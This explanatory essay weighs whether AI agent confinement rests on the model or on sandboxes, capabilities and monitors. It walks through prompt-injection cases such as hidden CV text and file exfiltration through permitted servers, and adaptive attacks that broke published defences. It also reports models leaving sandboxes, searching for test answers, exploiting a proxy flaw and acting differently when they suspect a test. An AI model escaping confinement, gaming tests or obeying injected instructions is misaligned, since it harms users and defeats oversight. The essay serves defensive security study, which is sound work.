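# Whether confinement guarantees for AI agents belong to the model or the surrounding system

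## What is confinement, and what counts as a guarantee?

In computer security, confinement means keeping a program from reaching, changing or passing on anything beyond what its operator has granted it. The term dates from 1973, when the concern was a program written by a stranger that needed its customer's data to do its job. The problem is current again because operators now give extensive access to AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as a command shell, a browser or a database. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from the company that develops the Claude models, describes how agents routinely get enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which the company would have refused outright a year earlier.

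An operator who grants that much wants some assurance about what the agent cannot do. That assurance can depend on the model, meaning the trained network and its learned behavior, or on the ordinary software and hardware around the model.

### One step of an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." A separate, ordinary program called the harness queries the model, carries out the actions specified in its output and returns the results to it.

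*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows one request through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the project. The harness builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model replies with a structured request to run a shell command that prints the README. The harness runs the command on the user's machine, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The model then either requests another tool call or ends the turn with a closing message. One turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

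Suppose the same machine holds a file of passwords, and the operator wants the passwords to stay there. The operator can put a limit in five places.

The developer can train the model to leave credentials alone, and the operator can add a written instruction to do the same. Both change what the model tends to request. In the harness, a runtime monitor (trusted code that sees every tool call and allows or denies it) can refuse a command that touches the credentials file. The harness can also stop and ask the user, though Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of such prompts and paid less attention as they saw more of them. The tools can also be narrower, such as one that edits a single folder instead of a shell that can do anything the user can.

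The operating system can run a tool inside a sandbox, which limits its access to files, the network and the host machine. The sandbox in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, allows reading but restricts writing to the project folder, and it blocks the network by default. Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer where the password file doesn't exist unless the user shares the folder that holds it. Egress control limits which outside destinations a program can contact over the network, so an agent that has read the passwords may still have nowhere to send them.

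A limit covers only the calls that pass through it. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies to the shell tool that comes with Codex, and that tools users add have to enforce their own limits. Web search and a few other tools can run on the vendor's servers, in which case a call has usually finished by the time it appears in the operator's harness. So an agent described as running in a sandbox may have tools that the sandbox doesn't cover. Codex also sends the model a written description of its sandbox, but the sandbox works the same way whether or not the model follows the description.

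### Lampson's confinement problem

Most of these limits restrict which files and hosts an agent can reach. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, took that part as more or less solved and turned to a remaining problem. When a customer runs a service, a program that someone else owns, access controls keep the service away from the customer's other files, but it can still pass on the data it received for the job. The "confinement problem" is Lampson's name for the task of constraining the service so that it can transmit information only to its caller. He observed that a leak is harder to catch than bad work, because wrong outputs leave the customer with evidence and a leak generally leaves none.

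He sorted the ways out into three kinds of channel. Storage channels use anything the system keeps that the service can write and an outsider can read. A file in the owner's directory is the obvious case. A file lock is a less obvious one: if the system stops two programs from using a file at once, then whether the file is open is itself one bit of information, and the service can send a message bit by bit without writing a word. Legitimate channels are outputs the service is supposed to produce. Lampson's example is the bill, whose amount can encode data. Covert channels were never meant to carry information at all. A service can alternate heavy and light computing while another program watches the machine slow down and speed up. The channel is noisy and possibly very slow, but a suitable code gets the message through as long as the effect is not zero. (Current usage counts misused storage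 as a covert channel too.)

Lampson's first remedy was total isolation, under which a confined program calls no other program. This works but is quite impractical. His second rule lets a confined program call other programs if each is either confined or trusted. The supervisor, which today would be the operating system's kernel, cannot be confined, so the customer has to trust it. For legitimate and covert channels, he proposed that the caller determine everything that goes into them. The customer works out the bill from a published price list, and the supervisor slows the program down or adds dummy disk activity until its visible behaviour matches what the customer specified. Where that is too inefficient, one can instead limit how much information a channel carries. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously list every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

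An AI agent is in the same position as Lampson's service, but its legitimate channels, such as emails, code commits and web requests, can carry much more information than a bill. Lampson also required a confined program to forget everything between calls, while agents increasingly keep notes and memory files from one session to the next. He described confinement as a constraint that someone imposes while a program runs, "not an intrinsic property of a program". This bears directly on whether confinement guarantees belong to the model or the surrounding system.

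### Guarantees and rates

A guarantee is a stated property that holds for every behaviour of the confined part. Stating one properly means specifying the property, the threat model (what the adversary can do), the assumptions, and the trusted computing base. In *The seL4 Microkernel*, Heiser (2020) defines the trusted computing base as the part of a system that must operate correctly for the system to be secure.

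The kernel in Heiser's title, seL4, is a small operating-system core with machine-checked proofs, and its confidentiality proof is a compact example of a guarantee. The property is that secrets do not leak from one program to another except where the configuration allows it. Under the threat model, the confined program can run any code in the processor's unprivileged mode. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions, which include hardware that works as the formal model predicts, a few hundred lines of correct assembly code, and no misbehaving device that can write directly to memory. Whoever builds the system must also configure it correctly. The trusted computing base includes the kernel, which has about ten thousand lines of code; Heiser puts Linux at about twenty million. The proof covers storage channels inside the kernel but not timing channels, so it excludes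 some of the channels Lampson called covert.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs a benchmark of attacks on agents. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7, no longer its newest model, held the attack success rate on it to roughly 0.1% for a single attempt and around 5–6% after a hundred attempts by an attacker who adapts. These low rates are useful measurements rather than guarantees, because they cover only the attacks tried against one model in one set of scenarios. They don't limit how often an attack that nobody has thought of yet could succeed.

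Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) explain in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that when an operator relies on a model to enforce a rule, the model becomes part of the trusted computing base. The assurance is then "inherently conditional and statistical", meaning it holds with a probability that depends on the inputs and the context. They imagine a monitor that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests, leaving 1% for an attacker to exploit. If attempts were independent, the probability of at least one success in a hundred would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who searches for weak inputs may succeed more often than this.

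A guarantee is not always better than a low failure rate. A 0.1% failure rate degrades gradually as conditions change, whereas a false assumption can void a proof. Most of the sandboxes that agents run in also have no proof, and were instead built, attacked and repaired by engineers, sometimes over many years. Such a sandbox is deterministic in the sense that it applies the same rule to the same request each time, so a request that exploits a hole in the rule will succeed each time.

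### Sources of harm and routes of escape

With agents, it is not obvious who the adversary in a threat model is. Anthropic distinguishes three sources of harm. First, a user may direct the agent to do damage, out of malice or carelessness. Second, the model may misbehave without being asked to. Claude models have "helpfully" left a sandbox to finish a task and searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. Anthropic writes that more capable models make fewer plain mistakes but are better at reaching a goal in ways no one thought to forbid. Third, an outsider may attack the software around the model by conventional means or use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content the agent reads so that the model follows them.

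*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. One candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve the application. SQL injection, an older attack on databases, also passes off data as a command, but programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets one as the other. A model has no such separation, because it receives everything as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark the untrusted parts and train the model to give them less weight, which makes the attack less likely to succeed but doesn't create a boundary between instructions and data.

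Hidden text of that kind is a crude form of prompt injection. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes attacks that look more like social engineering. One of them, a plausible office email about a restructuring, worked half the time in testing. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved.'"

Whatever the source of the trouble, it becomes an escape only if the agent reaches a resource or sends out data that the operator meant to withhold. Escapes in published cases have taken four routes, and each defeats a different part of a guarantee.

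The agent may exploit a flaw in the boundary. In an OpenAI test of hacking ability, the trusted computing base included a proxy that fetched software packages and provided the only network access. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had found a previously unknown flaw in the proxy and used it to reach the internet, and OpenAI's later technical report gives the same cause.

Confinement can also fail because someone leaves the boundary open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces escapes from the company's own tests to machines that had live internet access by mistake, although the prompt told the model that it had none. The assumption of a correct configuration was false, so the escapes didn't require any software to fail.

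A permitted path can also be misused. Cowork's egress control allowed traffic to Anthropic's servers because the product cannot work without them. A malicious file in a user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key, and Claude uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's account on those servers. The control enforced its rule correctly, but the rule restricted where data could go, and the operator cared about who would receive it. Lampson called this kind of path a legitimate channel, though this one can carry far more data than his example, a bill. Anthropic concluded that permission to contact a domain amounts to permission to use every function reachable there.

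Finally, code may run before an otherwise sound boundary applies. Claude Code used to read a project's settings at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so settings in a downloaded project could run an attacker's commands without the user's consent. Similarly, the seL4 proofs cover the kernel only once it has loaded correctly, which excludes about 1,200 lines of boot code.

### Two answers

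The case for putting guarantees in the surrounding system is that a boundary there does not depend on why the model made a request. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that asked it, among routine setup steps, to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so nothing about its source was suspicious, and Anthropic thinks a human contractor would have done the same. Blocking the network path would have kept the credentials from leaving in every run. Anthropic's rule is therefore to contain the agent through its environment first and steer the model second. David C likewise asks designers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards outside the model, and to consider not using a model at all where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Christodorescu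 and colleagues take a similar view in their academic work, calling provable defences on top of a probabilistic trusted computing base "perhaps impossible".

*Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the danger of superhuman AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues the opposite. It says that an AI that cannot affect the world is safe but useless, and that letting it affect the world, even only through a person who acts on its advice, gives up that safety. Lampson's own rules strengthen this argument. He could close off the bill as a channel because the customer can work out the correct bill in advance, but a customer who could work out the correct bug fix or email in advance would not need the agent. A boundary can narrow such a channel, but the model still largely determines what goes through it. The site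 therefore presents AI that wants good outcomes as the alternative, describing it as possible in principle without claiming that anyone has built it.

OpenAI holds some of each view. It designs its products on the expectation that some manipulation will succeed. It also expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a person does, but adds that relying on such a model will not always be feasible or affordable. After a model built for long tasks failed in unforeseen ways during internal use, the company worked on both the model and the surrounding system. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) lists better alignment of the model, new monitoring and more control for users.

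## What can be promised about the model?

Developers publish how often a model misbehaved in tests, but they do not promise that it never will. In its May 2026 account of containment, Anthropic wrote that training, system prompts and classifiers influence what an agent tends to do but not what it could do, and that protection at this level "will never be 100% effective".

The attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.7, about 0.1% on one attempt and 5–6% after a hundred, come from that account. Auto mode is a Claude Code setting in which a classifier decides on tool calls that would otherwise need the user's approval. According to the same account, it stops about 83% of "overeager" actions before they run and misses about one in six.

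Anthropic's broader claims about its models are also judgements about probability. The headings of its *Risk Report* (2026) call strong covert capabilities "unlikely", expected harm from known misalignment "low", and severe misalignment that nobody has noticed "very unlikely". An operator can't turn these judgements into a statement about what a particular agent will never do.

### Current attack success rates

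Newer figures appear in system cards, which are developers' reports on their tests of new models. Anthropic retired the benchmark it had used for Opus 4.7 before it reported on Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, because its models had been at or near the top score for several releases. The replacement, built with Gray Swan, two government institutes and other developers, has 28 scenarios in which attackers use hidden instructions to try to make an agent do something irreversible, such as leak private data or send money. The test uses 1,130 attacks that competition participants wrote and that worked well across different models.

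A single attack attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For its predecessor, Opus 4.8, the rates were 0.5% and 5.5%. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include such safeguards, so the gap between the models themselves could be larger than the measured gap.

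Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, describes the model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. But in tests of coding and computer use, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models evaluated. Resisting an outsider's hidden instructions and refusing a user's harmful ones are separate traits, so a good score on one is little evidence of the other.

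### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

As in the earlier calculation for an imperfect monitor, if k independent attempts each succeed with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At 0.1% per attempt, that is about 9.5% after a hundred attempts. A million attempts would produce about a thousand successes on average, whether or not they are independent, as long as they are as effective as those in the benchmark.

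The measured rate of 5–6% after a hundred attempts is below the 9.5% expected if the attempts were independent, and other models show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that older model's rates as 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. Independent attempts would have reached about 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred.

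The main reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack always succeeds in one scenario in a thousand and never succeeds in the rest. The success rate is then 0.1% after one attempt and still 0.1% after a hundred, because repeating the attack doesn't change the outcome in any scenario. More generally, 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens out as p rises, so averaging its results over a mixture of easy and hard scenarios always gives a lower figure than applying it to their average p.

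Attackers who learn from failure have the opposite effect, since their tenth attempt is better than their first. Both effects are present in tests with Shade, a Gray Swan tool that refines its attacks over many tries. The table uses Anthropic's published results for Opus 5 with extended thinking and no added safeguards, including a separate browser test with attacks by professional testers. The last column shows the formula's prediction from the attempt-level rate.

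| Setting | Scenarios × attempts | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 × 200 | 0.56% | 13 | about 27 |
| Computer use | 14 × 200 | 0.54% | 1 | about 9 |
| Browser | 129 × 10 | 3.70% | 11 | about 41 |

In the computer-use test, all of the successful attacks (about 15) fell in one of the fourteen scenarios, where roughly 7.5% of attempts succeeded. An operator whose deployment resembles that scenario faces about fourteen times the published average risk and has no obvious way to find this out beforehand. Failures can also cluster across users. Anthropic points out that one set of hidden instructions on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it, so an attacker who finds something that works can use it on many people at once.

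Anthropic describes its threat model for these tests as deliberately generous to the attacker, who practises on the test scenarios and gets many attempts. A real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the target and risks detection with each try. That is fair, but the coding test is also easier on the model in one respect. Shade's attacker practised on earlier models before Anthropic ran it against Opus 5, so the 0.56% is the rate for attacks carried over from other models. An attacker who had practised on Opus 5 might do better.

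### What a score of zero means

With auto mode on, none of the browser attacks on Opus 5 succeeded, with or without extended thinking. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* described this as a possible solution to the problem. The result is a large improvement on Opus 4.8 without safeguards, against which 31.5% of attempts succeeded.

But a finite test can't show that the success rate is zero. If n independent attempts all fail, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level, because (1 − 3/n)^n is close to 5%. For the 1,290 attempts in one configuration, that limit is about 0.23%. Attempts within a scenario are related, so it is safer to use the 129 scenarios as n, which raises the limit to about 2.3%. Both limits assume that future attacks will resemble those tested.

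An earlier test result shows why that assumption matters. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had withstood every attack in a coding environment without needing safeguards. In the July coding test, attacks on the later Opus 4.8 succeeded 7% of the time with extended thinking and 17% without. This suggests that the earlier result depended partly on the attacks in use at the time. It doesn't show that the models got worse, because the tests were different.

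Resistance to attacks also does not reliably improve with a model's general ability. In the browser test without safeguards, attackers succeeded on 0.93% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 and 29.7% against the more capable Mythos 5, both with extended thinking.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The best evidence that a low attack success rate can mislead comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions. They attacked twelve published defences with methods suited to each. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

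The attacks covered prompt injection and jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get around the developer's rules. All of them follow a simple loop. An attacker proposes some text, scores how close it came to working, keeps what looks promising and revises it. Depending on the defence, the proposals came from gradient calculations, a language model trained by reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search, or people. More than 500 people took part in a public competition.

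Three of the defences rely on prompting. Spotlighting, for example, marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay more attention to it, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content. A standard set of fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1%, but the evolutionary search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences.

Another three defenses train the model on examples of attacks. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on a fixed benchmark for agents, but the search reached 96% in the same setting. Reinforcement learning reached 100% against Circuit Breakers, a training method meant to prevent jailbreaks.

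Four of the defences are detectors, separate models that screen text for attacks. Attacks succeeded against three of them more than 90% of the time, and against PIGuard, the most resistant, 71% of the time. Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary office instructions, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also have blocked a lot of legitimate text.

The remaining two defenses rely on something the attacker doesn't know. One, MELON, runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If both runs make the same tool call, the call probably came from an injection. The search for attacks succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the second run, and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

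On a selected subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the human participants collectively succeeded every time. The authors conclude that "empirical evaluations cannot prove that a defense is robust". At most, a test can show that determined attempts to break the defense failed.

There are limits to how far these results generalise. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and, in some cases, access to a detector's confidence score. They caution against comparing the defences, since each was tested in its own setting. The models tested were older than Opus 5, and the paper gives no success rate for current ones. All twelve defences depend on how a trained network responds to text the attacker wrote, and none removes the agent's access to anything.

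Researchers had already learned this lesson from earlier work, most of it on image classifiers, which an attacker can fool with tiny changes to a picture. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, even though their designers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues think that language-model defences are now tested less well than image-classifier defences were a decade ago.

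Practice has changed somewhat since then. The paper by Nasr and colleagues appeared at USENIX Security, a major security conference, in 2026, and Anthropic cites it in the Opus 5 system card as a reason not to rely on fixed sets of attacks. The card still presents a fixed set, the 1,130 attacks from the competition, before the adaptive tests.

### What the rates leave out

An attack success rate measures only how a model responds to attacks. On the 28-scenario benchmark, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded within 15 attempts only 2.6% of the time, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of a British government test of the model's hacking ability.

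Tests of a model's own conduct are also weakened because the model may recognise them as tests. Anthropic examines the internal activity of its models for signs of this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports the company's finding that Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic offers little estimate of how the behaviour changes, or even in which direction. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the measured rate of misbehaviour is too low, and repeating the test won't correct it.

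### Undecidability

A guarantee about the model would need a proof, and there is a well-known argument that no such proof is possible. It starts from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 about properties of what programs compute, as opposed to how their code is written. Rice showed that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether the program has it.

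*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the same kind of reasoning to AI. Suppose a procedure could always determine whether a given program, run on given data, would harm people. Take any harmless program T and build a new program that runs T and then, if T finishes, does something harmful. The new program causes harm exactly when T finishes, so the procedure could determine whether any such T finishes. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves it. So no containment method that depends on analysing arbitrary programs for harm can always be right.

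The proof is sound, but it only rules out a procedure that works for all programs. It is often possible to prove something about a particular program, as the seL4 proofs do for one kernel. A checker can also reject anything it can't prove safe. It will then reject some harmless programs, which engineers routinely accept.

A boundary can confine a program without predicting what the program will do. A runtime monitor can always check whether a network request's address is on a list of permitted addresses. A program with no path to the network can't send anything over it, whatever the program computes. The monitor doesn't need to judge what is harmful, but it also can't detect harm that arrives through a permitted address.

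Undecidability is not really the obstacle for language models either, because one could in principle check every prompt. The number of possible prompts is finite, and producing one token (a word or piece of a word) takes a fixed amount of computation. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 prompts of just 1,000 tokens, so a useful proof has to cover enormous numbers of prompts at once.

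### Limits on training and filtering

A language model's final step normally assigns every possible next token a probability above zero. Under plain sampling, every output is therefore possible, however unlikely training has made it. The harness can reduce a token's probability to exactly zero by refusing to accept it, but that guarantee comes from the harness rather than the model.

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2023) shows, within a mathematical framework, that if training makes an unwanted behaviour rarer without eliminating it, some prompts can bring it back, and longer prompts can make it more likely. The framework considerably simplifies a model by treating it as a mixture of well-behaved and badly behaved parts that can be distinguished using a prompt. The theorem also proves only that such prompts exist, and they might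 be long or hard to find.

A separate filter for bad prompts and outputs can fail in principle, as Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They assume that the filter has less computing power than the model, which is usually the reason for having a separate filter. They also assume the security of certain cryptographic tools, including time-lock puzzles, which take a set amount of computing time to solve, even with many processors working in parallel. A model with enough time to solve such a puzzle can read a harmful request hidden in it, but the faster filter can't distinguish that prompt from a harmless one.

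"On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment" shows that for some language models no efficient prompt filter works, and that filtering outputs is also intractable in a natural setting. It concludes that safety can't come entirely from filters outside the model, and that the model's own judgement has to be part of it.

The theorems count against relying on the surrounding system only where it uses filters that try to tell harmful content from harmless content. A rule that blocks all traffic to an address does not need to read the traffic, so it blocks hidden messages too. The difficulty returns wherever the operator has to let some content through, because something must then judge that content. This happens in the channels that Lampson called legitimate, such as an agent's emails and code. The theorems also show that filters fail for some models, but not how often the filters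 on deployed products fail.

### Verifying neural networks

Researchers have nonetheless proved properties of particular neural networks, usually that every input in a stated region produces an output within a stated set.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked properties of 45 neural networks designed to advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had 300 artificial neurons and took five numbers as input, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. One property was that if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays on the right side of a fixed threshold. Their program proved properties like this for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region each property covers.

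They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete for networks of this type, so the worst-case verification time is expected to grow exponentially with network size. Later tools have handled image classifiers with millions of parameters, but mostly for narrow properties, such as whether small changes to a given picture can alter its label. Even these proofs rest on assumptions that can fail. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that networks could violate supposedly verified properties because the verifiers had ignored rounding errors.

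For bigger networks, one can settle for certified robustness, a guarantee that small changes to an input won't change the answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to an image many times and take the network's most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A a lower bound on the probability of the most common answer, and p_B an upper bound on the probability of any other. No change to the image smaller than

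R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can then alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, R is about 1.16.

The method treats the network as a black box, so it works at any size. It estimates the probabilities from samples, so the certificate holds only with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the method certified correct answers for 49% of test images against changes smaller than 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A change of 0.5 is about the same size as changing one colour value of one pixel by half its range.

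Distance is a reasonable measure for pictures but works badly for text, since adding "not" to an instruction is a small change that reverses its meaning, while a complete paraphrase may leave it intact. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) present a method that can still certify a guarantee for text. It runs a safety filter on the full prompt, then on versions with the last token removed, the last two removed, and so on up to a limit. If an attacker appends a disguise no longer than the limit to a harmful request, one of these versions is the original request, so the method catches the disguised prompt whenever the filter would have caught the original.

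That is a real guarantee with a clear proof, but it depends on the filter classifying the original request correctly. The certificate doesn't help if the filter misses a harmful request in plain language or if the attacker rewords the request.

The same problem affects any attempt to prove that a model is harmless. A condition like "far away and much slower" can be written as inequalities about distance and speed, but there is no comparable formula for a harmful email. Whether an email is harmful depends on who reads it, what they already know and what the sender was authorised to share, most of which is not in the text. A developer could train another network to judge harm and prove that it would always judge the agent's output harmless, but the proof would then depend on how accurately that network judges harm.

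Researchers have made some progress on proofs about transformers, the kind of network that language models use. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. They found that understanding how a network worked made the proofs shorter. However, the task has an exact right answer, and the networks were tiny compared with those behind an agent.

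### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a three-part system for getting formal guarantees about advanced AI without having to prove everything about the network. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a bound on the probability that it fails to. The authors, who include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, think testing alone is not enough for systems that could do catastrophic damage.

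Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) made a related proposal in *Provably Safe Systems*. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a small, simple program can check one. People could therefore let a powerful, untrusted AI write both a piece of software and a proof that the software is safe, and use the software only if the checker accepts the proof. Nobody would have to understand the AI or believe anything it said. The trusted computing base would contain the checker and the specification, but not the AI.

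The usual criticism is about the world model and the specification. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof is about symbols, and tells us about the real world only as far as those symbols describe it accurately. For the threats that people worry about most, he thinks no adequate description is in sight. For instance, a proof that a DNA synthesiser can't produce anything dangerous would need a rule for deciding which sequences are dangerous. That rule would require a model of human biology far more exact than any that exists, and precise data about the model's starting conditions.

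Supporters can reply that a world model doesn't have to be complete. It can include uncertainty and use pessimistic assumptions where knowledge is poor. A system can also check for signs that events have departed from the model, and switch to a simpler, safer mode when they do. Much of engineering depends on imperfect models, with safety margins to cover the errors. This argument seems right for bridges and aircraft, where decades of experience show how large the errors usually are. It is less convincing for an AI that persuades people or does new science, since no one has comparable experience of how models fail in those areas.

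The objection is much weaker when the property concerns a computer. The machine's data structures record which files a program can open and which other programs it can send messages to, and people designed those structures to follow exact rules. A world model of a computer is still an idealisation, because it may omit hardware faults and timing effects. But it requires no theory of biology or human behaviour, and the specification can be as simple as "this program never writes to that file".

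## How do capabilities confine a program?

Proving that a program never writes to a certain file requires knowing every way the program could get the right to do so. Capability systems make this manageable because a program can use only the resources it holds references to, and it can get new references only through the ones it already has.

Capabilities go back to a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn about computers that run many programs at once. *Thinking About Capabilities* (Shapiro, 2004) gives their definition of a capability as the name of an object paired with a set of rights to it. Programs must not be able to forge the pair, so the operating system keeps it out of their reach. Unix file descriptors work in nearly the same way. When a program opens a file, the kernel returns a number that points to an entry in a table in kernel memory. The program can use the entry but can't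 edit it, so it can't turn a right to read into a right to write.

In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated the principle of least privilege, that each program should have only the rights its task needs. Miller and Shapiro show in *Paradigm Regained* that ordinary systems fall far short of this. A game of Solitaire needs only a window, mouse clicks and perhaps one file for saving the game, but on a normal computer it runs with all of the user's rights. It could search the user's email for information to sell without breaking any of the system's rules.

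### Access lists and ambient authority

Solitaire has these rights because most operating systems control access with access lists. The rights in a system form a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each resource. An access list is one column, stored with the resource, and shows who may use that resource. A capability list is one row, stored with the program. Because both come from the same table, many researchers considered them equivalent.

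Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, argue that the table leaves out how programs refer to resources and how the entries change. Under access lists, a program requests a file by name, and the system checks whether the user running the program may open it. The program doesn't specify which right it is using. Miller and colleagues call this ambient authority and compare it to a door that opens automatically for anyone allowed through.

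Two Unix commands that both copy a file show the difference. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the shell passes two names to the program `cp`, which then opens the files itself. Because the user might name any file, `cp` needs access to all of them. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files and passes `cat` two file descriptors, which are all that `cat` needs. On ordinary Unix, `cat` still has the rest of the user's rights, which a capability system would remove.

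Access lists are also coarse. Running programs come and go too quickly to list, so the lists name users, and every program a user starts gets the same rights. In a capability system, each running program has its own list, and a user can start a program with only a small part of their own rights. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that the two approaches differ in a small model language. Access control lets a program get a reference it has no right to use and blocks only its use, while their capability rules stop the program from getting the reference at all.

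### The confused deputy

The best-known argument against ambient authority is a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how Tymshare's compiler recorded statistics in a file in a system directory called SYSX, so the staff gave the compiler permission to write to files in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

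Every component had worked as designed. The compiler had some rights from Tymshare and others from the user, and when it made a request to the operating system, it had no way to specify which rights it was using. Hardy considers the obvious repairs. The compiler could reject any file in SYSX, but some users had good reasons to write there. It could reject the billing file by name, but SYSX contained other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one was added. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two sources of rights, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. The last time Hardy wrote out the rule for opening a file, it contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

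In a capability system, the compiler would hold a capability to write to the statistics file, and the user would pass it another for the output file instead of the file's name. A user who can't write to the billing file has no capability for it, and so can't trick the compiler into writing to it.

An AI agent that runs with its user's full rights and reads text from strangers can be misused in the same way as the compiler. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a post from the software security company Semgrep, makes this comparison, predicts that the web of AI agents will "proliferate confusable deputies at superhuman rates", and recommends capabilities as the remedy. Suppose an assistant can read and send all of a user's email, and a stranger's message contains hidden text asking it to forward the latest bank statement. The stranger has no right to the statement, but the assistant does, so if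 it complies, the mail server receives a valid request from the user's account. As with the billing file, someone decides how to use a right that another party supplied.

Capabilities would help if the assistant only had to summarise the stranger's message. It would hold a capability to that message and nothing else, so it couldn't open the bank statement even if the hidden text mentioned it. But many tasks need both the inbox and outgoing mail. Miller and colleagues point out that removing ambient authority only makes it possible to write a deputy that nobody can confuse. The deputy must still keep track of which right is for which purpose. A compiler can do this with two variables, but a language model can't do it reliably, for the same reason that it can't keep instructions apart from data.

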